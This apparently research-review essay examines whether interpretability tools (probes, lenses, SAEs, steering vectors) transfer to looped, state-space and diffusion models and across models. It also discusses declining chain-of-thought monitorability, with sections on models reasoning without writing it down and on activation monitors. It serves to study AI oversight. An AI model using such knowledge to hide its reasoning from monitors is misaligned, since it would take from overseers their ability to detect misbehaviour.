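Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argued in autumn 2026 that neurons are easier to read than researchers had assumed, including in mixture-of-experts models. Many researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss (average prediction error) by only 2.9%. Goodfire also grouped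 each neuron's activations by context and reason, and most neurons had only one group. Automatically written descriptions of neurons also predicted their behaviour.

If Goodfire is right, auditors could depend less on one of the assumptions in the table. Each model needs a newly trained SAE, which may represent the activations badly. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training, though someone would still have to describe them for each new model.

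The pruning result is the weakest evidence here. Removing the smallest activations is the least harmful way to remove 92% of them, and a model can rely on few neurons at a time without each one having a clear meaning. Pruning could also do serious damage on rare inputs, which matter most to an auditor, even if the average loss rises only slightly. The other two results are more direct evidence of meaning, but they depend on the texts Goodfire used.

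One objection, from testingthewaters, is that a description that fits a neuron's behaviour on familiar text may fail on unusual inputs. In the post, testingthewaters suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Another suggested test is whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt, which is the black-box baseline applied to neurons. Even so, testingthewaters considers it fairly reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over to private architectures.

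### State-space models

An attention layer lets each token look back at stored vectors for all the earlier tokens. A state-space layer keeps a single state of fixed size instead and updates it at every token. In simplified form:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t is the state, and y_t is the layer's output. The matrix A_t controls how much of the old state is kept, B_t controls what the layer writes into the state, and C_t controls what the layer reads from it.

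Head attribution doesn't apply to a pure state-space model, which has no attention heads. In a hybrid, it covers only the attention layers, so an auditor could miss information that travels through the others. Probes can still read the residual stream, but a state-space layer's state may hold information about an earlier token that won't reach the residual stream until later. A negative probe result is therefore weaker evidence of absence than it would be if the probe could also read the state.

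In an early test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose applied three interpretability methods developed for transformers to Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a related recurrent model. The methods were steering, the tuned lens (a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer) and probes for knowledge in models fine-tuned to give false answers. Most of them worked, and some could be improved by using the models' recurrent state. This is good evidence that tools built around the residual stream don't need attention, although the models were small by current standards. Later work has turned to the state itself, and *WriteSAE* (2026) develops sparse autoencoders for it.

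Replacing attention with a state does not by itself add layers, so it gives a model no obvious way to do more sequential reasoning before it writes a token. That is why the table's prediction for chain-of-thought monitors is no direct effect.

### How a looped transformer works

Looping does change the amount of work a model can do per token. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the basic design with a starting step and a repeated one:

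h_0 = P(x)

h_(r+1) = F_θ(h_r), for r = 0, …, R − 1

P turns the input x into a first set of vectors. The model runs these through F, a block of L layers with weights θ, and feeds the output back into F until it has made R passes. G then turns the output of the last pass, h_R, into a prediction of the next token. The model stores L layers in its block but applies R × L layers in sequence.

Ouro-1.4B, a small open model, was trained to run the same block of 24 layers four times, so each token goes through 96 layer steps. Layer 20 runs at steps 20, 44, 68 and 92, so researchers who read from it need to specify the pass as well as the layer. A probe trained on the first pass may do badly on the third, because the layer's input has already been through the whole block twice.

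Interventions have a similar problem. Code that adds a steering vector at layer 20 adds it on every pass unless the user limits it to one, so the effect may build up or later passes may undo it. Changing the weights of layer 20 changes all four passes. Some designs give each pass a few weights of its own, so the layer differs slightly from pass to pass.

*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) combines looping with a mixture of experts. The router receives different vectors on each pass and may pick different experts, so a repeated layer may not use the same neurons each time.

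The number of layers in sequence also affects how much reasoning a model needs to write down. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of work in a single step of computation. For harder problems, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input. A model that makes more passes through its layers can do more of this work before it writes anything. But a looped model is not always deeper than an ordinary one. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* compares 8 layers run twice with 16 ordinary layers, which have the same depth, so knowing that a model loops is not enough to predict how much reasoning it can leave unwritten.

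### Tools tested inside the loop

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examines eight open models from four families, with about 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, and separates two designs. In a carry loop, such as Ouro, the prompt enters once, and later passes get information about it only through the vectors they receive. In a re-read loop, such as Huginn, the vectors start as random noise and the prompt enters again on every pass.

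At the end of a pass, the logit lens has an advantage in looped transformers that it lacks in ordinary ones. Every pass ends at the same point in the network, so the output layer receives vectors from where it was trained to take its input. Wang and Reid (2026) checked this on Ouro in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* and found that the lens's top token at the end of a pass matched the model's final choice 60–92% of the time.

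Within a pass, the lens can fail completely at one layer and work at the next. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn, which has two opening blocks, four repeated blocks and two closing blocks (the coda). With 16 passes through the repeated blocks, it applies 68 blocks in sequence. They gave it simple arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer immediately. They then decoded the vector after every block with both the ordinary logit lens and a "coda lens", which sends the vector through the closing blocks first.

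After the fourth repeated block in Huginn, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same vector. After the first repeated block, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced general words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher who had tried only the logit lens, and only after the fourth block, would have concluded that Huginn's activations were unreadable. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block is different because its output has to work as input to both the next pass and the coda. The right tool at the end of Huginn's loop is therefore the model's full output path, which includes the coda that the logit lens skips.

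The Jacobian lens also has trouble with looped models. Olszowiec and colleagues report that a version fitted across the whole unrolled loop fails at the boundary between passes in Ouro and works for only about two passes in Huginn. Wang and Reid found that a concept in Ouro does not survive this boundary and that the next pass computes it again. In Huginn, a concept that appears by the second or third pass stays readable through all sixteen, because the model keeps receiving the prompt as input. So if a probe can no longer detect a concept at the end of an Ouro pass, the model may still use that concept a few layers later.

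Probes also work in looped models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used them to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before the model committed to one. For the related task of ranking finished answers by quality, most of the useful signal appeared on the second pass, so a probe limited to the first would have missed it. However, on 1,164 questions that required longer proofs, the model's confidence in its tokens, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states raised the score by about 0.05, which was not clearly distinguishable from no improvement.

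*Inside the Loop* (2026) shows how to adapt activation patching, a causal test, by choosing a pass as well as a layer. It uses small models that must follow a chain of links from one number to another. After a chosen pass, the experimenters replace the model's vectors with those from a prompt that has the same links but a different starting point, then let the remaining passes finish. If the model relies on those vectors, its answer should change to the one for the new starting point.

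Methods that attribute behaviour to attention heads would need the most new work if each head changed its role on every pass, as researchers have found in looped image models. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this by describing each head with eight statistics about where its attention goes. They divided how far a head's statistics moved between passes by the typical distance between two different heads. A ratio of 0 means the head's role is fixed, and 1 means it has no stable identity. The eight models scored between 0.02 and 0.44, and about half of the movement was drift shared by all heads. In the last layer of each block, the only layer they examined, an auditor doesn't need a separate description of every head for every pass.

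An auditor can't tell which pass to read just from knowing that a model is looped. In six of the eight models, 76–89% of the answer's tokens had reached their final form after the first pass. In Huginn, only 33% had, and the model needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%. The two Ouro models with extra reasoning training predicted the next token of a prompt most accurately after one or two passes on most datasets, and their later passes introduced more errors than they corrected.

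Models of the same design can behave differently at different sizes. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token as settled if its vectors changed much less in late passes than in early ones. In Ouro-2.6B, 93–96% of tokens settled, compared with 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each layer approaches a fixed point, producing nearly the same vector on every further pass. One probe per layer might then be enough for all the later passes, but probably not in a model like Ouro-1.4B.

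These small models show little sign of reasoning at length inside the loop. The most likely token changed barely more often between passes on harder mathematics problems than on easy ones. Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in 67 sums that Huginn got right, expecting the intermediate number to appear before the answer. Both numbers rose quickly in the early passes, with the final answer ahead. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. It reached 24.9% when it could write out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues note that their lenses could have missed subtler reasoning, and a much more capable model could learn to use its passes better.

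### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and guesses all of them at once. It keeps some guesses, masks the other positions again and repeats. Each activation therefore belongs to a step as well as a layer and a position, and a position that is masked at one step may hold a word at the next.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They write that the usual recipe is "not plug-and-play". They had to decide whether the SAE should learn from masked or visible positions, and trained one for each. They also had to decide how to steer, because a single intervention covers only one of many steps. They added the feature's direction at all 30 steps, to every position in Dream but only to the still-masked positions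 in LLaDA.

With these changes, the SAEs produced features that another language model could describe, and steering with those features was often more effective than in the ordinary models. The steering score combined how strongly the intended concept appeared with how fluent the text remained. At layer 27, it was 0.38 for the better Dream SAE and −0.02 for Qwen. At layer 14, Qwen scored higher, with 0.14 compared with 0.11 for Dream. The layer where a tool works best in one model may therefore not be the best layer in another, even if the models have similar numbers of parameters. The diffusion models' advantage may come partly from the repeated intervention rather than from better features.

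Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's imperfect copy normally makes the model's predictions worse, and researchers judge the SAE by how much worse they get. In early layers of the diffusion models, the replacement sometimes made predictions better, which had no clear equivalent in the ordinary models. A benchmark that ranks SAEs by this measure can still be run on a diffusion model, but its results may mean something different there.

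### GPT-6 Astra and written reasoning

The safety of looping became a public issue in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Astra used it in part of its architecture. Critics feared that some of the model's reasoning would no longer appear as text. Several were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

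OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, expected monitoring to get harder, but not because of changes like this one. According to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, he also said that current frontier models, including Astra, were still within a factor of two of GPT-4's computational depth. If so, Astra's loops can't have added much unwritten sequential work per token.

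Chain-of-thought monitoring nevertheless became less reliable. In Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI reports lower monitorability than in earlier models on its standard evaluations. It measured monitorability as recall, the share of known misbehaviour that a monitor catches, separately for monitors that see only the written reasoning, only the actions, or both. OpenAI warns that if later models show similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current systems.

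*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) argues that a stronger model writes out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, not because of looping. Of two earlier OpenAI models, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason.

This plausibly explains why the text is shorter, but it doesn't help the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, an earlier set of tests, found that models are easier to monitor when they write longer reasoning. A monitor has less to read whether a model skips steps because it is more capable or because it loops. The cause does matter for predicting how well the monitor will work on the next model, because it determines which feature of that model to look at.

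In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything, and how far it can control the form of its written reasoning. Reasoning without writing improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before its later training). Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase a model's control over the form of its written reasoning.

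Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is the usual goal of the first stage of training, so the finding implies that ordinary progress makes this tool weaker, even with no change in architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and how well their fine-tuned versions perform without written reasoning. The post adds that architectural improvements can increase that ability further.

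Raschka may be right about Astra even if the critics are right about looping in general. Capability and architecture can both reduce how much a model needs to write, and it is uncertain how much each contributed to Astra's decline. Pachocki and colleagues call their proxies imperfect, and a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so a correlation across models doesn't show that perplexity is the cause. The correlation may still be useful for prediction, because a developer can measure perplexity before anyone has built a monitor for the model.

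Evidence for the trend also comes from outside OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on frontier models before their release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

According to its system card, OpenAI is investigating alternatives to monitoring a model's written reasoning, including activation monitoring. How well an activation monitor works depends on where and when it reads the model's activations. To test one on a looped frontier model, researchers would need to know which layers repeat, how many times they repeat, and whether the loop re-reads the prompt, because the best place to read in the small open models depended on all three.

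## Can a tool built in one model be carried to another?

Even when a new model's design suits a probe or a steering vector, someone has to build the tool for that model, which usually takes labelled examples, such as right and wrong answers. Labelled examples of a frontier model's misbehaviour are hard to get. Some researchers therefore build the tool in one model, where they have labels, and translate it to work on another model's activations.

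### The idea that models converge

Translation can only work if different models represent the same things in similar ways. Early evidence that they do came from model stitching, in which researchers join the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another with a small learned layer in between. The joined network often performs surprisingly well. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if their architectures, data and training goals differ.

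In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues learned mappings between the activations of small models. They used these mappings to move steering vectors from one model to another, for example to remove a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off).

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong et al., November 2026) makes the strongest case that tools do not need to be rebuilt for each model. Armstrong and colleagues carried tools from each of 11 open models to the other ten, which gives 110 ordered pairs. The models came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters.

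### How a map between models works

The researchers ran the same unlabelled prompts through a source model and a target model. For each prompt they took the residual stream at the last token, at the same relative depth in both models, and scaled it to length 1. If x is the source's vector for a prompt, the map's prediction of the target's vector is

M(x) = (x − μ_X)W + μ_Y

where μ_X and μ_Y are the average vectors in the two models. They found the matrix W by ridge regression, which minimises

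‖Y_c − X_c W‖² + λ‖W‖²

X_c and Y_c contain the vectors for all the prompts, one per row, with the averages subtracted. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large numbers in W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The models can have different tokenizers and vectors of different sizes, because the map only needs one vector per prompt from each model.

One of the tools was a correctness direction, which picks answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers built it from 50 labelled questions. For each question, they subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers from the vector for the right answer, and then averaged the differences across questions. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose vector lay furthest along this direction. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.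 They also built a sentiment probe from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

To carry a tool to the target, they passed the source's vectors for the labelled examples through the map and rebuilt the tool from the results. Apart from its length, the carried direction is the source's direction multiplied by W, because the averages cancel in the subtraction. They did not use the target's own labels to build it.

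They then compared the carried tool with a "native" one, built from labelled examples in the target itself. Recovery is the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

For the correctness direction, E is accuracy, and E_0 is the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Qwen2.5-72B got 58% on ARC this way and 93% with its native direction. A carried direction that reached 86% would have a recovery of (86 − 58)/(93 − 58) = 80%. Recovery means little if the native tool barely beats E_0, so the researchers left out those targets. For sentiment, they report accuracy instead of recovery.

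The controls were a random direction, a random direction at right angles to the native one, and a random source direction carried through the map. The last control tests whether the map turns any direction into a useful one.

### Which prompts the map needs

The researchers first fitted a general map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. They then added unlabelled prompts like those the tool works on, either the answer options for 200 questions from each question set or 256 reviews. The table gives averages over all the pairs they included.

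| Direction and map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried, map fitted on school mathematics only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Carried, general map | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Carried, general map plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Carried, general map plus the tool's own kind of prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Native | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |
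| Random | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

Random directions score far below zero on ARC because using one to pick answers is much like guessing, and the models do much better than guessing without any tool.

With the right prompts, the carried tools were nearly as good as native ones. The ARC figures are the least certain, with 95% intervals of −23% to 46% for the general map and 66% to 101% after adding answer options.

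The general map did badly on ARC even though its training data included 600 ARC questions. The correctness direction works on vectors for a question followed by a possible answer, but the general data contained only questions. So the map needs to be trained on prompts that produce the kind of activation the tool reads, and prompts on the same topic may not be enough. Adding the answer options for just ten questions from each set raised recovery from 16% to 43% on ARC and from 77% to 90% on TruthfulQA.

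A nonlinear map did not make up for the lack of better data. With general prompts alone, it raised ARC recovery only to 27% and did slightly worse than the linear map on the other two tests.

A third tool, the refusal direction, also transferred, and it was the only carried tool the researchers used to change behaviour. When they used it to make models refuse harmless requests, recovery was 54% with the general map and 102% with task prompts added.

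The source's labels helped the other two tools. Without labels, the researchers could still find the direction along which the target's vectors for answer options or reviews vary most, and use that as the tool. On ARC this was worse than using no tool, and on sentiment it was 22 points less accurate than the native probe. A later section covers how much labelling a carried tool can save.

The choice of source model mattered on ARC. The correctness direction recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, when it was carried from the two smallest models, and at least 86% when it was carried from any larger one. The native direction hardly helped those two small models, so there was no good tool to carry. This could be a serious problem for frontier models, because a small model may not have the ability or behaviour that an auditor wants to detect.

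### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues also derived a score that estimates, without labels from the target, whether a map's training data suit a given tool. Suppose that the two models really do correspond linearly, so that y = xA + b plus random noise. A is the true relation between them, which nobody knows, and W is an estimate of it. Let δ be the tool in the source model, such as the average difference between right and wrong answers. On average, the native tool in the target is then δA, and the carried tool is δSA, where

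S = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹ X_cᵀX_c

The only difference between the two tools is S, which shrinks δ more in some directions than in others. If s measures how much the map's training prompts vary along one of their main directions of variation, S multiplies that part of the tool by s/(s + λ). This is close to 1 where the prompts vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary at all. The coverage score is the length of the tool after this shrinking, as a share of its original length:

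c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

The researchers proved that the angle θ between the average carried tool and the average native tool satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. So κ is 1 if A stretches the tool by that factor, and larger if it stretches the tool less. When c is 1, the carried and native tools point in the same direction.

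In an invented example, the source model has only two dimensions. Ordinary questions vary a lot along the first dimension and very little along the second. The second dimension matters mainly when an answer follows the question. The tool is δ = (0.6, 0.8), λ is 1, and A leaves every vector unchanged, so κ is also 1.

| | General prompts | With task prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Variation s along each dimension | 99 and 0.25 | 99 and 19 |
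| Share of the tool kept, s/(s + 1) | 0.99 and 0.20 | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Carried tool | (0.594, 0.160) | (0.594, 0.760) |
| Coverage c | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Angle from the native tool | 38° | 1° |
| Largest angle the formula allows | 52° | 15° |

With general prompts, the map loses most of the tool's second part, so the carried tool points in the wrong direction. The added prompts fix this without labels showing which answers are right.

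In more than 16,000 runs with real models, higher coverage went with higher recovery. The rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and the two question sets, and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, compared with 4% for those below 0.8. But the coverage needed for good recovery depends on the tool. On TruthfulQA, the general map had recovery of 77% with average coverage of 0.64, while on ARC a map with coverage of 0.77 recovered 73%.

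Coverage doesn't predict how well tools will transfer between particular pairs of models. Across refusal pairs that all used the general map, its correlation with recovery was −0.05. This is because the formula contains the source's vectors and the tool, but the target affects it only through the choice of λ, so one source gets nearly the same score for every target. The information specific to the target is in A, which is unknown. A developer could therefore get a coverage score close to 1 for a new frontier model and still end up with a bad tool if that model doesn't correspond linearly to the source.

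To compare pairs, the researchers replaced some of the target's activations with the map's predictions and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. Picking the source whose map caused the least change raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67% under the general map. The best source, known only in hindsight, would have given 80%. An auditor can use this measure to help choose among several source models, but it only weakly predicted which targets would be difficult for refusal.

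### Maps that fail on a new domain

The same group had earlier published much less encouraging results in *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026). They fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on either TruthfulQA or school mathematics, then tested each map on the other subject. They measured fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Within a subject, the average R² was 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for mathematics. On the other subject it fell to −3.83 and −1.73, and all 20 pairs failed in both directions. They concluded that models keep verbal and mathematical reasoning in separate parts of their activation space, so each kind of reasoning needs its own map.

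The coverage account explains these failures more simply. The earlier maps failed because they had no data from the other subject. In the November study, maps fitted on one of nine domains also failed on the other eight, with an average R² of −1.94, but one map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, almost as good as nine specialised maps. However, adding domains only helps auditors who know which ones to include. A map fitted on eight domains still failed on the ninth (−0.62), and an auditor may be looking for a behaviour that appears in situations nobody has thought of.

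Coverage may also explain a pattern in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025). In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a steering vector for Bulgarian and English worked 31% of the time when it was built in that model, but 1% of the time when it was transferred from the 9-billion-parameter version. Vectors for languages that are more common in web text transferred better. The map may have been trained on too little text in the rarer languages, although the two models may also represent those languages less similarly.

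A good overall fit does not guarantee a useful tool either. *Thinking in Different Spaces* also replaced a weaker model's activations with translated ones from a model that knew the answer. This corrected about 25% of the weaker model's errors, counting only the best of 128 settings for each pair of models. The correction rate was almost uncorrelated with R² (r = −0.07). In the later study, fit predicted recovery about as well as coverage did, but the researchers measured fit on the tool's own prompts.

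### Carried directions that did no better than random ones

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own "misalignment direction" reduced this, for example from 83 to 32 of 115 answers in Llama. The control directions had much less effect in three of the four models, and the result for the fourth, Gemma, was borderline.

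Syed then carried the directions between models with ridge maps. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the number of answers with unwanted code by 13 to 46, but in each case at least one control direction had at least half the effect. Syed concludes that the carried directions worked by generally disrupting the target model rather than by acting specifically on misalignment.

Limited coverage can explain only part of this. The maps used 115 prompts, which can span at most 115 directions in spaces with far more dimensions, so the maps may have lost much of the misalignment direction. That would make a carried direction weak or inaccurate, but it wouldn't make random directions effective. The random directions may have worked because of their size. Each was as long as the direction it was compared with, so if the carried directions were longer than the native ones, their controls were also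 stronger. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every control at the lowest strength at which the target's native direction worked. Syed also intervened in the last layer, while Armstrong and colleagues mostly intervened halfway through the network.

In Syed's study, directions carried from one model to another did better when used only to detect misalignment. They separated activations of the original and fine-tuned models with 72–93% accuracy for 11 of the 12 model pairs. Some of these figures are very uncertain. The direction carried from Llama to Gemma had an accuracy of 93%, with an interval from 8% to 97%.

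### Small models

Agarwal (2026) reports that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. The coverage formula has no term for model size, so it doesn't explain this limit. Armstrong and colleagues didn't find such a limit. Refusal recovery was 97% and 102% in their two smallest target models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

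The studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Agarwal, 2026) counted how often steering had an effect at the best strength for each of 20 ordered pairs of models. Carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, native ones 68.0% and a baseline 65.7%. The 3-point lead of carried over native directions could easily be chance, since it rests on only five models (p = 0.14). Native steering beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so there was little effect to carry.

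### Information that models share but barely use

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models that represent a problem in similar ways also solve it in similar ways. They trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then used each probe to predict whether another model would. The carried probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

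Usama and Chang then removed the information that the probe relied on and checked whether the models' answers changed. Only 1.5% changed, but this test used just the five problems that all 14 of their main models had solved. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it to choose their answers.

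Coverage only concerns whether a direction survives the translation, and a direction can survive perfectly without affecting behaviour in either model. The result is compatible with the success of the carried correctness direction, because Armstrong and colleagues used that direction only to score answers. Scoring answers may be enough to detect lies, but a tool meant to prevent them must also change the model's behaviour.

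The low figures may also partly reflect the choice of probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, increasing the penalty on large weights moved a probe's direction steadily closer to the one that affected behaviour, but too strong a penalty made the direction worse. Usama and Chang used only one penalty strength, so they may not have removed the information that the models use.

### What this means for the convergence hypothesis

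Usama and Chang also tested the Platonic hypothesis more directly, on 16 models and 800 problems. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to each other:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' centred vectors for the same prompts, and the score runs from 0 to 1. The average score was higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. If models become alike because they all learn what the world is like, they should be most alike on problems they can solve. Untrained models with random weights were also more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of the similarity between models must therefore come from their shared architecture.

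They report that similarity falls from 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on an answer to 0.274 in the layers after it. They therefore predict that findings about how models process input will transfer, but findings about later reasoning will not. The drop is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper they give a score of 0.917 for deep layers, and Armstrong and colleagues found 0.84 halfway through their models and 0.76 after the last layer.

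High similarity between models doesn't ensure that a tool will transfer. The models in the November study had similar representations overall, yet the general map carried only 16% of the ARC gain. Armstrong and colleagues therefore describe convergence as agreement within the regions that a map was trained on, which is a weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis. It gives a reason to try transferring a tool to a new model, but not to assume that the tool will work there.

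Because untrained models are similar to each other, the case for transfer would be stronger with a control that tests whether a probe also transfers between two untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* showed that probes can sort film reviews well even in a network with random weights. If a sentiment probe did transfer between two such networks, its success in trained ones might come from the wording of the reviews rather than from a shared concept of sentiment. The controls in the November study changed the direction but kept the same networks, so they don't rule this out. The concern is weaker for ARC, because wording alone rarely reveals which answer to a science question is right.

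### Larger models and more complex tools

Armstrong and colleagues tested only linear directions and a linear probe, and only in open transformers. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, went somewhat further within one model family, using linear maps to carry a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models, the largest of which was a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a model check its reasoning less often. After Vitenko tuned its strength for each model, it shortened answers to mathematics problems by 30–35%. On competition problems it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points, in the original model as well as the larger ones.

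Vitenko also carried over a more complex tool, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. With linear maps, the pair could read and rebuild activations from two larger Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, without further training. Even in the model the tool was built for, the rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variation on web and chat text and only 30% on written reasoning.

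Chen and colleagues carried SAE weights between models of different sizes and used them as a starting point for training a new SAE in the larger model. This reduces the compute needed for training, but it doesn't show that an auditor could use a carried SAE without further training or testing. The November study did not test SAE features or circuits, which may need a different kind of map.

None of these studies carried a tool into a closed frontier model, where only the developer, or someone with the developer's permission, could fit the map. The developer would also have to choose where in the model to apply the tool. Armstrong and colleagues chose to steer refusal halfway through each network, but when they tested Qwen2.5-72B's native direction, built from the model's own labelled prompts, it had no effect at that depth at any strength and worked fully at three-quarters of the depth.

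They needed labels from the target for the evaluation too, because recovery compares the carried tool with a native one. Without these labels, a developer could still build a carried lie detector and calculate its coverage, but could not measure how many lies it misses.

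## Can a cheap test on the new model predict whether a tool will work?

A developer who has no labelled examples of a new model's misbehaviour can still measure other things about the model. Several researchers have looked for measurements that need little computing and correlate with a tool's later success. A developer could use a good one to decide which tools are worth building before running a full test.

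Such a measurement could help with three questions. The first is which concepts a tool can handle in a given model, such as whether a steering vector will work better for sentiment or for geography. The second is which setting to use, such as the layer or the steering strength. The third is how reliable the tool will be on a model where nobody has tested it. This question is harder, and a measurement that works well for the first two may not help with it.

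### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Most of this research concerns steering vectors. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, turns the logit lens into a test of whether steering will work. The test needs a set of prompts that each have a one-token right answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", where the answer is "France". The user runs a prompt through the model, takes the vector after some layer ℓ and sends it straight to the output layer. The score A_lin is the share of prompts for which the right answer comes out on top:

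A_lin(ℓ) = (number of prompts i for which argmax_v (W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ,i))_v = t_i) / N

Here h_ℓ,i is the vector for prompt i after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is the rescaling step before the output layer, W_U is the output layer's matrix, t_i is the right answer and N is the number of prompts. If the right answer ranks first for 82 of 200 prompts, A_lin is 0.41. The user repeats this for every layer and records the highest A_lin. The test requires no training, and according to Billa it adds about 10% to the compute of an ordinary run.

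Billa then tested whether the peak predicted how well steering would work. For each concept, Billa chose one answer as the target and computed a steering vector by taking the average activation on prompts with that answer and subtracting the average on prompts with other answers. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and recorded how much the target's probability rose. The main test used pairs of opposed answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with matching templates and similar numbers of prompts on each side. Across up to 24 of these concepts, the rank correlation (ρ) between peak A_lin and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on each of five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

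A low A_lin can mean that the concept is missing or that it is present in a form the output layer can't read. To tell these apart, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct each layer's vectors before they reach the output layer. The accuracy after this correction is A_mlp.

| A_mlp | A_lin | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not yet represent the concept | No steering method works |
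| High | Low | The concept is there, but not in the output layer's format | Simple steering vectors fail, but SAE features might work |
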